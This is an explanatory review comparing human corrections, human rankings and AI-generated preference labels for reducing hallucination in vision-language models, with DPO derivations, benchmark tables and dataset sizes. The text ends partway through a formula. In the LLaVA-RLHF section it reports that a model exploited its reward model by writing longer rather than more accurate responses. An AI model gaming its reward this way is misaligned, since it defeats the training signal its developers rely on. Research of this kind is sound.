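# Human corrections versus AI feedback for reducing hallucination in vision-language models: annotation cost and data efficiency

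## Visual hallucination and the feedback used to reduce it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Papers also call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM), a large vision-language model (LVLM) or a large multimodal model (LMM). These models often state things that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Further training can make hallucinations rarer, but it needs examples of better and worse answers to the same image. People can judge the answers, but they are slow and must be paid, while another model can judge them in bulk. Since 2023, research groups have built training sets both ways, from about a thousand responses corrected by hand to tens of thousands judged by a model. The main points of comparison are cost and how much hallucination each label removes.

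### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of most vision-language models. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A connecting module maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents text. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Errors can enter at any of these points. The match between image and text representations is imperfect, and the training descriptions contain mistakes. The language model has also learned strong associations between things that tend to go together, and these can override what the image shows.

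Imagine a photograph of a cat asleep on a chair, next to a table that holds two cups and a bowl. A model describes it like this:

> A cat is asleep on a chair next to a table. On the table are three cups and a laptop.

The image shows two cups and no laptop, so the model's statements about the laptop and the number of cups are hallucinations. Its failure to mention the bowl is an omission, which hallucination rates don't include.

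The laptop is a typical mistake, since tables with cups on them often have laptops too. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, tested how often LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, adds objects that would usually appear in a scene. For the ten objects most common in living rooms, its hallucination rate was 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% on images of living rooms. Annotators on the same project also corrected errors in model responses. Of their corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and the rest concerned attributes, actions and miscellaneous errors.

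### Three forms of label

A ranking label needs a second response to the same image. Suppose the model also produces this one:

> A cat is asleep on a chair. The table beside it holds two cups and a vase.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, showed crowdworkers two responses and asked which had fewer hallucinations or, if they tied, which was more helpful. Here a careful worker picks the vase description because it has one error and the laptop description has two. The two responses and the worker's choice form a preference pair. The label doesn't show where the laptop description went wrong, and it marks a description with an imaginary vase as preferred.

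A segment correction needs only the laptop description. The annotator changes "three" to "two" and "a laptop" to "a bowl" and leaves the rest unchanged. The original and edited texts form a preference pair, and the edited text, which is preferred, is free of hallucinations if the annotator corrected it properly. In *RLHF-V*, the annotated responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so the cat example is shorter than average but has about the usual number of edits.

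A labeler model can also provide the label, and preference pairs made this way are AI feedback. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split each response into separate claims and turn each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Are there three cups on the table?" The labeler model takes the image and the question and gives probabilities for "yes" and "no". A claim fails when "no" is likelier, and the response's score is minus the number of failed claims. An accurate labeler gives the laptop description −2 and the vase description −1, which produces the same pair as the crowdworker's choice. If the labeler wrongly accepts the laptop, both responses score −1 and the pair is dropped, because the method keeps only pairs with unequal scores. Other projects use a labeler model to rate whole responses or write corrections.

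These forms also differ in who wrote the text. Responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and *RLAIF-V* uses only these. An edited response is mostly model-written text, with a few words supplied by a person.

### How a pair changes the model

Sun and colleagues took the older route from preferences to a better model. They trained a separate reward model to predict the crowdworkers' choices, then used reinforcement learning to make their vision-language model score well with it. Many of the later methods that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cover in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant of it. DPO trains on the pairs themselves by pushing down this loss:

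$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image and the prompt, *y_w* is the preferred response and *y_l* is the rejected one. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response *y*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Δ(*y*) is the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), which is positive when training has made *y* more likely and negative when less likely. The constant β controls how strongly departures from the reference model affect the loss. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

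In the cat example, the corrected description is *y_w*, the original is *y_l*, and β is 0.5, the value in *RLHF-V*. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. If training makes the corrected text 1.5 times as probable as it was and the original half as probable, the logarithms become 0.405 and −0.693, a difference of 1.099. Multiplying that difference by β gives 0.549, σ(0.549) is about 0.634, and the loss falls to 0.456. With β = 0.1, the value in *RLAIF-V*, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.640, so the model has to move further from its reference for the same reduction in loss.

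The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the corrected text fell to 0.9 times its old probability and the original to 0.3 times, the loss would again be 0.456, even though the corrected text had become less likely. The 2025 survey lists one variant, mDPO, that adds a term to prevent this.

The formula also shows why the form of the label might matter. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the corrected pair, both responses are identical through "On the table are", so those terms cancel. The remaining difference is almost entirely between "two cups and a bowl" and "three cups and a laptop". In the ranked pair, the wording diverges halfway through the first sentence, so the loss also rewards differences in phrasing unrelated to the image. *RLHF-V* argues that a model needs more ranked data to average out this noise.

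### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks supply most of the figures in this field, and they count different things.

**Object HalBench**, in the version that *RLHF-V* introduced, uses 300 photographs from COCO, a public collection with exhaustive labels for 80 common types of object. The model describes each image in detail, ChatGPT extracts the objects it mentions, and comparing them with the COCO labels shows which are false. The response-level hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one false object, out of those that mention any COCO object. The mention-level hallucination rate is the share of all object mentions that are false. Older papers report similar rates called CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i. The laptop description mentions a cat, a chair, a table, cups and a laptop, so it counts as one hallucinated response and adds one false mention out of five. The wrong number of cups affects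 neither rate.

**MHumanEval** has 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human annotators mark the hallucinated segments in each response and sort them into objects, positions, numbers and others. The usual figure is the percentage of responses with a hallucination of any type, which tends to be much higher than the Object HalBench rate. In the *RLHF-V* tests, GPT-4V (OpenAI's 2023 vision model) hallucinated in 13.6% of responses on Object HalBench and 45.9% on MHumanEval.

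**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions covering eight question types and twelve object topics, chosen because they made the original LLaVA model hallucinate. A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, using a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer. A grade of 3 or more means no hallucination, and within each half of the scale, more informative answers get higher grades. Papers report both the average grade and the share of answers with a hallucination, and one can improve while the other worsens. After reinforcement learning, the smaller of Sun and colleagues' models rose from 1.76 to 2.05 on the average grade, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 67% to 68%. In *RLHF-V*, human judges determine the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate instead, so rates reported under the same name can come from different procedures.

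**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses no language model as judge. Annotators listed every visible object in 1,004 images, and a program compares the nouns in a model's description with that list. Its CHAIR score is a mention-level rate, calculated for each response and then averaged, and its Hal score is a response-level rate. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a second list, of absent objects the annotators thought a model might hallucinate. Cover measures object coverage, the share of objects in the image that the response mentions. The laptop description has a Cover score of 80% because it mentions four of the five objects and misses the bowl.

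Coverage matters because a model can avoid errors by saying less. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4V had a lower mention-level hallucination rate than the open model Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher response-level rate (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered 67.1% of the objects, against 49.4% for Qwen-VL. A longer description has more chances to include an error, even when each mention is more reliable.

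AMBER has a separate part with yes/no questions, such as "Is there a laptop in this image?". Answers are scored by accuracy and by F1, which combines precision and recall on the questions whose true answer is "no". *RLAIF-V* reports only this part, so its AMBER figures don't include a hallucination rate for free-form descriptions.

### Relative reductions and percentage points

If a hallucination rate falls from 54.5% to 10.5%, it has dropped by 44 percentage points, or by 80.7% of its starting value. These are the response-level figures on Object HalBench for the 7-billion-parameter model in *RLAIF-V*, and the paper's abstract quotes the 80.7%. Relative reductions are fine as long as the reader knows the starting rate and the measure. The *RLHF-V* abstract says that training cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%. That is the rate for objects alone on MHumanEval, and other measures of the same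 model give quite different answers:

| Measure | Before | After | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHumanEval, objects only | 33.6% | 21.9% | 11.7 | 34.8% |
| MHumanEval, all types | 74.7% | 55.5% | 19.2 | 25.7% |
| Object HalBench, response level | 50.5% | 12.2% | 38.3 | 75.8% |

Between the two MHumanEval rows, the larger fall in points is the smaller relative reduction.

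### What one example is

Reduction per example is the fall in hallucination rate divided by the number of labelled examples. It is difficult to use for comparing human and AI labels because papers count examples in at least four units: instructions (an image with a prompt), responses, preference pairs and corrected segments. Four responses to one instruction can yield up to six pairs, while one corrected response yields one pair, however many segments the annotator fixed.

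The estimated data efficiency of human corrections depends heavily on whether they are counted by response or by segment. In *RLHF-V*, fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of questions and answers about images, lowered the hallucination rate for all types on MHumanEval from 74.7% to 65.1% without any corrections. The corrections then lowered it by another 9.6 points. That is about 6.9 points per thousand responses, given 1,400 responses, or about 2.6 points per thousand corrected segments, given roughly 3,700 segments.

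Published dataset sizes mix these units. *VLFeedback*, by Li, Xie and colleagues, reports over 82,000 instructions, while the 2025 survey describes the same dataset as 80,000 scored responses. Sizes also change after publication. The *RLHF-V* experiments used 1,400 prompts, but the released set has 5,700 corrections, according to SourcePulse's *RLHF-V by RLHF-V*, a summary of the project's code repository. The pair count for RLAIF-V below comes from SourcePulse's summary of that project, *RLAIF-V by RLHF-V*. Human datasets can also be large. *MM-RLHF* contains 120,000 annotated comparison pairs, though it covers video, safety and mathematics as well as hallucination.

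| Dataset | Size | Labeler |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 comparisons | People |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 corrected responses in the paper, about 5,700 as released | People |
| VLFeedback | Over 82,000 instructions | GPT-4V |
| RLAIF-V | 83,132 pairs | Open models |
| MM-RLHF | 120,000 pairs | People |

The size of a released dataset can differ from the amount of data any one model trained on. Each model in *RLAIF-V* trained for four rounds of 4,000 instructions, with at most two pairs per instruction, for a total of no more than 32,000 pairs. This is well under half of the 83,132 pairs in the release. A calculation of hallucination reduction per example should use the 32,000 figure.

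## How human segment corrections train a model

### Collecting the corrections

In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues set out to correct Muffin, a model that joins an image encoder called BEiT-3 to a language model with 13 billion parameters. They assembled 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction-tuning dataset and others written by GPT-4 to ask for a detailed description, such as "Explain the image's various components in depth." Muffin answered the prompts, and annotators replaced only the segments that the image contradicted. Fewer than half of their corrections concerned objects, so Object HalBench can't measure most of them.

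Every response in this first set came from Muffin, so the annotators corrected the mistakes that Muffin tends to make. The project's code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023), lists later additions. In December 2023 the team added 1,065 corrections of responses from LLaVA-13B. The January 2024 release, with about 5,700 corrections, also covers models such as Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, and its images include paintings and landmarks. The paper's main results come from the original 1,400.

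### The case for editing over ranking

Yu and colleagues treat the difference between a preferred response and a rejected one as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

*Y_p* is the behavior people want, such as mentioning only what is in the image. *Y_s* is shallow bias, a feature that correlates with the preferred responses but isn't why people preferred them, such as frequent use of a certain word. *Y_n* is linguistic noise, meaning different ways to say the same thing. A model that learns the shallow bias gets better at producing that feature instead of the behavior people want. Noise slows learning but doesn't bias the model.

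An example from Sun and colleagues' instructions to crowdworkers shows how small *Y_p* can be. Two responses explain, in almost entirely different words, why a couch is a good place for a cat to sleep. The only factual difference is that the first wrongly places the cat's front paws under its chest instead of in front of it. A model trained on this pair gets one label for two whole paragraphs, with no indication that the label is about the paws. The example also shows how easily a ranking goes wrong. As printed in the 2023 paper, the label marks the first response as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation below it attributes the error to the first response and finds none in the second.

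Real crowdworkers also had trouble labeling consistently. In the published version of their paper, Sun and colleagues put the consistency of their human labelers at 69%. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time. If the 69% is the agreement between two workers who err independently and equally often, each worker gets about 19% of labels wrong.

A segment correction removes most of the noise and, unlike a ranking, supplies the right answer. Yu and colleagues say that it also excludes shallow bias, but this argument is weaker because edits can have patterns of their own. If annotators often delete an invented object without replacing it, the preferred texts will tend to be shorter, and the model may learn to say less. The paper gives the average response length only after correction, so it's hard to tell whether this happened.

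Editing also keeps the preferred text close to what the model would have written, and one of the paper's side experiments suggests that this helps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V, which can recognize more in an image than Muffin can. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate for all types on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. They attribute the rise to the model having learned to write at GPT-4V's level of detail without being able to recognize that detail. The model only imitated the descriptions, with no rejected responses to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that training on preference pairs from GPT-4V would have the same effect.

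### Dense DPO

Plain DPO gives every token in a response the same weight, though only a few of them carry the correction. Yu and colleagues use a variant, dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), that gives the corrected tokens more. It keeps the DPO loss but replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i|x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i|x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

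Here *y_u* is the set of tokens in unchanged segments, *y_c* is the set in corrected segments, and *p* is the probability of each token given the image, the prompt and the text so far. The weight γ is 5. The same formula scores the rejected response, with the original wrong words as *y_c*. It also applies to the reference model's probabilities.

Suppose an annotator corrects "On the table are three cups and a laptop" to "On the table are two cups and a bowl". Seven words stay the same and two change. If each word is one token and corrected tokens have a weight of 5, the total weight is *N* = 7 + 5 × 2 = 17. The two corrected words carry 10/17 of the weight, or 59%, compared with 2/9, or 22%, if all words were weighted equally.

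Suppose training doubles the probabilities of "two" and "bowl" in the corrected sentence, halves those of "three" and "laptop" in the original, and changes nothing else. Doubling a word's probability adds log 2 ≈ 0.693 to its log-probability, and halving subtracts the same amount. So Δ(*y_w*) is 5 × (0.693 + 0.693)/17 = 0.408, and Δ(*y_l*) is −0.408. Their difference, 0.815, multiplied by β = 0.5 gives 0.408, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.510. With γ = 1, the same changes would lower the loss only to 0.619.

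In a full-length response, the corrected words are a smaller fraction of the text. The paper doesn't report the length of corrected segments, but if they average two words, a typical response has about five corrected words out of 64. Those words would carry 8% of the weight if all words counted equally, and 31% with γ = 5.

Dividing by *N* keeps the length of a response from affecting its score. It also makes the loss fall more slowly as the log-probabilities change. Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities without dividing, so the changes in the example would lower its loss to 0.223. A pair that produces little further training signal under plain DPO still produces a good deal under dense DPO. The two methods therefore differ in how much weight they give corrected words and in how quickly the training signal fades.

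Before dense DPO, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, and the project's released training script uses the resulting model as the reference model. They also turned off random image cropping, a common way to add variety to training data, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions and so teach the model to describe things that aren't in the image. The dense DPO stage made seven passes over the 1,400 pairs in batches of 32, or about 300 updates, and took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

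### What the corrections changed

Yu and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one ingredient removed or changed. All figures in the table are response-level hallucination rates, and the first four come from MHumanEval.

| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All types | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% | 58.3% |
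| Corrections with plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| Corrections with dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 54.2% |

The 34.8% reduction reported in the abstract refers to the rate of responses that invent an object. On MHumanEval's 146 items, the number of such responses fell from 49 to 32. The corrections account for the whole reduction, since tuning on VQAv2 alone slightly raised the rate.

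Across all hallucination types, VQAv2 tuning and the corrections each removed 14 responses with a hallucination, taking the total from 109 to 95 and then to 81. VQAv2 tuning produced most of the improvement on numbers, probably because the dataset includes many counting questions. The corrections produced all of the improvement on positions. On MMHal-Bench, VQAv2 tuning accounts for 10.5 of the 16.7 points. People wrote the VQAv2 answers too, and the figure of 1,400 doesn't include them. If a model has already trained on such data, its improvement would probably be closer to the corrections' share than to the full amount.

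The evidence that dense DPO beats plain DPO is thin. Their overall hallucination rates differ by two points, or three responses. Dense DPO did better on positions but worse on numbers. No run tests the weight γ separately from the division by *N*. *CHiP* (2025) gives the general idea some support, since a different token-level objective gave the LLaVA model lower hallucination rates than plain DPO on four datasets. But in *RLHF-V*, the corrected pairs clearly matter more than the special loss. Cropping made the overall rate worse but gave the lowest object rate in the table, even though it should encourage errors such as invented objects.

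The improvement looks much larger on Object HalBench, where the response-level rate fell by three quarters and the mention-level rate fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. Yu and colleagues don't report this benchmark for the partial versions, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from VQAv2 tuning. They also don't measure object coverage, but they note that GPT-4V's responses mention 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V's. GPT-4V's mention-level rate is 7.3%, so the two models are about equally accurate per object mentioned.

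It is less clear whether the corrections made Muffin itself less informative. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades general helpfulness, the score for detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6, while conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1. Informativeness on MMHal-Bench also rose, from 33.4 to 40.0. Yu and colleagues call the overall result comparable to the base model, which seems fair, but greater caution about detail would explain the drop in the description score.

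The RLHF-V researchers also tested whether the model still mentions objects that are typical of a scene but absent from the image. Its hallucination rate for the ten most common living-room objects was 5.5% across all images and 8.0% in living rooms. Across four kinds of scene, the average increase from all images to the matching scene was 1.7 percentage points, against 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V. Models with lower rates have less room for a gap in points, which explains part of the difference. The relative increase for living rooms was 45% for RLHF-V and 66% for LLaVA-1.5. The comparison omits Muffin, RLHF-V's base model, so it doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

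### Ranking labels with a reward model

LLaVA-RLHF, by Sun and colleagues, is the main alternative from the same year that uses human feedback. It also begins with supervised training on human-made data: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and 23,000 image captions from Flickr30k. The team then took 10,000 held-out conversations, sampled new final responses from the tuned model, and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 in total to say which responses were better.

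The reward model is a copy of the tuned vision-language model that outputs a single number, *r*, for a whole response. Its training loss is −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), which is the DPO loss with learned scores in place of log-probability ratios. The reinforcement learning stage uses 72,000 prompts and penalizes the vision-language model for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model can score any number of new responses as the vision-language model changes, so the same human labels can support much more training. However, the reward model's mistakes also carry over to the vision-language model. On 500 held-out comparisons, the reward model agreed with the human label 65% of the time, not far below the workers' own consistency.

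Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the vision-language model learned to exploit the reward model by writing longer responses instead of more accurate ones. The 7-billion-parameter version's average grade on MMHal-Bench stayed at 1.8. This is the kind of shallow bias that concerned Yu and colleagues. To correct it, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra facts that people had written about each image, such as five captions. They also penalized long responses and wrong answers to questions with known answers. With these changes, the grade rose to 2.1.

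At 13 billion parameters, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the original LLaVA to 55% after supervised training, then rose to 57% after reinforcement learning. The 84% is inflated because the benchmark targets the original LLaVA's mistakes. Neither size of model hallucinated less often after reinforcement learning, the stage that used the ranking labels. Helpfulness did improve, with the larger model's score on LLaVA Bench rising from 85.2 to 95.6. This isn't very surprising, since workers broke ties by helpfulness.

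The *RLHF-V* abstract reports that its model beat LLaVA-RLHF with 1,400 labels against 10,000. On MHumanEval, the hallucination rates across all types are 55.5% for RLHF-V and 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF. But LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training, scored 61.0%, so much of LLaVA-RLHF's deficit may come from its older base model. A more recent comparison has the same problem. On a version of MMHal-Bench with a judge that can see the image, *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 78% for LLaVA-RLHF and 58% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its table presents LLaVA-RLHF as an addition to LLaVA-1.5, but Sun and colleagues built it on the original LLaVA. If these scores are for their released model, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of ranking labels.

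### Marking errors without correcting them

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) divides preference data into rankings and corrections, with RLHF-V as the human example of corrections. An earlier human dataset, M-HalDetect, fits neither group. To build it, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, sampled four InstructBLIP descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators, who first had to reach 85% accuracy in a training course, labeled segments of the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective remarks, such as that a street looks lively). They did not write corrections for the inaccurate segments.

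With no second text there is no preference pair, so the team changed DPO to work on one segment at a time. They call the result fine-grained DPO (FDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}, \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here *y* is a single segment, and *x* is the image, the prompt and all the text before that segment. If an annotator has marked "a laptop" as inaccurate and training halves its probability, then *r* is −0.693, *k* is 0.693, and with β = 0.5 the segment's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.535.

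The loss does not control where the lost probability goes, which could be to "a bowl" or to "a vase". Yu and colleagues criticize this in *RLHF-V* because the model learns what not to say without ever seeing the right alternative. The loss also has a mathematical gap. The derivation of DPO writes the reward for a response as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. It does not cancel for a single segment, but FDPO leaves it out anyway.

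FDPO still reduced the share of inaccurate words in InstructBLIP's descriptions, excluding analysis, from 29% to 17% when human annotators checked 50 new images, which is the 41% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. With more random word sampling, at a temperature of 1, the share was 25%. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version that treated analysis as undesirable, and the benefit disappeared, with 30% of words inaccurate, or 42% at a temperature of 1. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, so a model that avoids analysis keeps writing after it has run out of accurate details to add.

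They also used the marks to train a reward model that judges each sentence. InstructBLIP wrote 64 descriptions of an image, and the one with the best score became the answer. This brought inaccurate words down to 13%, at 64 times the cost of generating a single description. The same reward model helped other models when it chose from 16 descriptions. For LLaVA the share fell from 19.5% to 16.6%, and for mPLUG-Owl from 52.4% to 29.3%. (The abstract calls the mPLUG-Owl result a 57% reduction, but these numbers give 44%.)

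M-HalDetect used 12,800 descriptions for training, about nine times as many as the responses in *RLHF-V*. This ratio doesn't measure how efficient marking segments is relative to correcting them, because the base models differ and the share of inaccurate words isn't comparable to the share of responses with any error. The share of inaccurate words is also easier to improve with filler, since every safe, obvious word lowers it. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that their model's descriptions became slightly more generic after training.

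### 200 corrections against 2,200 rankings

Only one experiment in these papers compares corrections and rankings on the same model. Yu and colleagues trained the model on increasing numbers of corrections, up to the full 1,400. Its hallucination rate and number of hallucinated segments on MHumanEval both fell quickly as the data grew. They expected more corrections to bring further gains but had no larger set to test this. They then replaced the corrections with 2,200 ranking labels on hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. With only 200 corrections, the model reached a hallucination rate comparable to the one it reached with all 2,200 rankings.

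This comparison is much better evidence than one between finished systems, because the model being trained and the benchmark are the same, and people made both sets of labels. However, the two sets of labels differ in more than format.

The biggest difference between the corrections and the rankings is probably which model generated the responses. The corrections fix Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compare responses from Sun and colleagues' LLaVA model. Muffin might never have made many of the errors in those responses, and training it to avoid them would help little. Rankings of Muffin's own responses might have worked considerably better.

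The prompts differ too. Yu and colleagues deliberately included requests for detailed descriptions, which also make up about a third of MHumanEval, while the rankings come from LLaVA's conversations. The two datasets also had different annotators and instructions, and the rankings had a high rate of disagreement that better-trained workers might have reduced. Dense DPO matters less to the comparison. It needs marked segments, which rankings don't have, but the corrections did nearly as well with plain DPO.

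The eleven-to-one ratio also depends on counting responses rather than corrected segments. At the average rate, 200 corrected responses contain about 530 corrected segments. For each segment, an annotator had to find an error and work out what the image shows, whereas a ranking requires reading two responses and making one choice. Sun and colleagues also collected their rankings to train a reward model that would then score responses to 72,000 prompts. Using the rankings directly leaves out this step, which was meant to get more use out of them.

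A cleaner test would have the same annotators rank pairs of Muffin's responses and correct others, on the same prompts and for the same number of hours, then train a model on each set with plain DPO. Yu and colleagues don't report such a test. Their result makes it likely that a model learns more from a correction than from a ranking, but the factor of eleven compares two particular datasets and can't be attributed to the format alone.

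## How GPT-4V and open models produce preference labels

A labeler model can rank responses, as human annotators did for LLaVA-RLHF, or correct them, as annotators did for *RLHF-V*. It can also check a response one claim at a time, which would be tedious for a person. In an experiment that compared several kinds of AI label on equal amounts of data, how the labeler model was prompted mattered more than how strong it was.

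### Rating whole responses

Li and colleagues' VLFeedback dataset starts with 82,385 instructions from ten existing collections. About half are general questions and requests for descriptions. The rest include tasks on documents and medical images, misleading questions, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. For each instruction, the team collected one response from each of four models picked at random from a pool of twelve, which included LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V itself.

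GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and the four responses in a single request, which kept API fees down. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave a reason for each rating. For visual faithfulness, 1 means the response is significantly inaccurate, 3 means it may have subtle inaccuracies, and 5 means it accurately reflects the image. The team averaged the three ratings to score each response, then compared the responses in pairs. Four responses make six pairs, or about 494,000 for the whole dataset, and 399,400 remained after the team dropped pairs with equal scores.

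The labels reflect general quality, not just hallucination, because each response's score is the average of its ratings for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. A less accurate response can therefore be preferred. For example, ratings of 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics average 4.33, while ratings of 3, 4 and 5 average 4. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings also have similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that a response's perceived helpfulness influenced GPT-4V's faithfulness ratings.

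GPT-4V also misreads images. One instruction asks whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall, and all the human annotators agreed that there is. GPT-4V gave full marks, an average of 5, to a response that said there was no such clock. It gave the correct response 1 for faithfulness and an average of 3.67. It rated both responses 5 for helpfulness, although they contradict each other. Training on this pair teaches a model to deny an object that is in the image.

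Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the pairs with plain DPO and named the result Silkie. The training raised the model's average grade on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench from 2.89 to 3.02 out of 6, even though its average answer grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later compared hallucination rates for the same two models. On MMHal-Bench, the rate was 43% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 41% for Silkie, a difference of two answers. On Object HalBench, the response-level rate fell much further, from 36.0% to 25.3%. Object coverage on AMBER rose from 53.2% to 55.8%, so Silkie didn't become more accurate by saying less.

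Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V's ratings added anything to simpler rules by also building preference pairs without them. One set always favored the longest response, and another always favored GPT-4V's response. On the perception half of MME, a broad benchmark of yes/no questions, the original model scored 1,439 and Silkie, which was trained on the ratings, scored 1,540. The model trained to prefer the longest responses scored 1,334. The model trained to prefer GPT-4V's responses scored 1,210, partly because it wrote detailed answers where the benchmark required a fixed format. The ratings evidently captured more than a response's length or which model wrote it.

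When Li and colleagues trained a model on fractions of VLFeedback, its general ability improved only with a large amount of data. Scores on MME and MM-Vet, a test of combined skills, barely changed with up to a fifth of the dataset, or about 16,500 instructions and tens of thousands of GPT-4V's preference pairs. At a fifth, the MM-Vet score was 45.1, slightly below the 45.7 the model scored before this training. With all the data, it reached 49.9. Neither benchmark measures hallucination in free-form descriptions, so a smaller set of ratings might still reduce that.

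### Finding errors and rewriting them

Xiao and colleagues automated the job of the RLHF-V annotators, with one model to find the errors and another to fix them. They call their method HSA-DPO, for hallucination severity-aware DPO. It builds its pairs in five steps:

1. The model that is to be improved describes images from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have boxed and labeled the objects. It also answers reasoning questions from VLFeedback.
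2. GPT-4 compares each sentence of a description with the Visual Genome labels, and GPT-4V compares each answer to a reasoning question with the image. For every sentence with an error, they give its type (object, attribute or relationship), an explanation, and a severity from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene.
3. The team trains an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus, to produce the same reports without the Visual Genome labels. This is the detector.
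4. The detector marks the errors in a response, and LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrites the response to remove them.
5. The rewritten text becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one.

Only the second step needs a proprietary model. *RLAIF-V* (Yu et al.) reports that that step involved about 6,000 descriptions and that the detector has 40 billion parameters.

People still contribute to these labels, because GPT-4 works from text and relies on Visual Genome's human annotations. Those annotations may be why the detector became more accurate than GPT-4V. On MHaluBench, a public test of hallucination detection, the detector classified 85.6% of claims correctly, against 79.3% for GPT-4V alone and 81.9% for GPT-4V with extra visual tools. On a set that Xiao and colleagues labeled by hand, GPT-4V caught 98.7% of the wrong segments, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were wrong.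 A rewriter that acted on those flags would remove many correct details.

The training loss gives more weight to responses with worse errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - S\,\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

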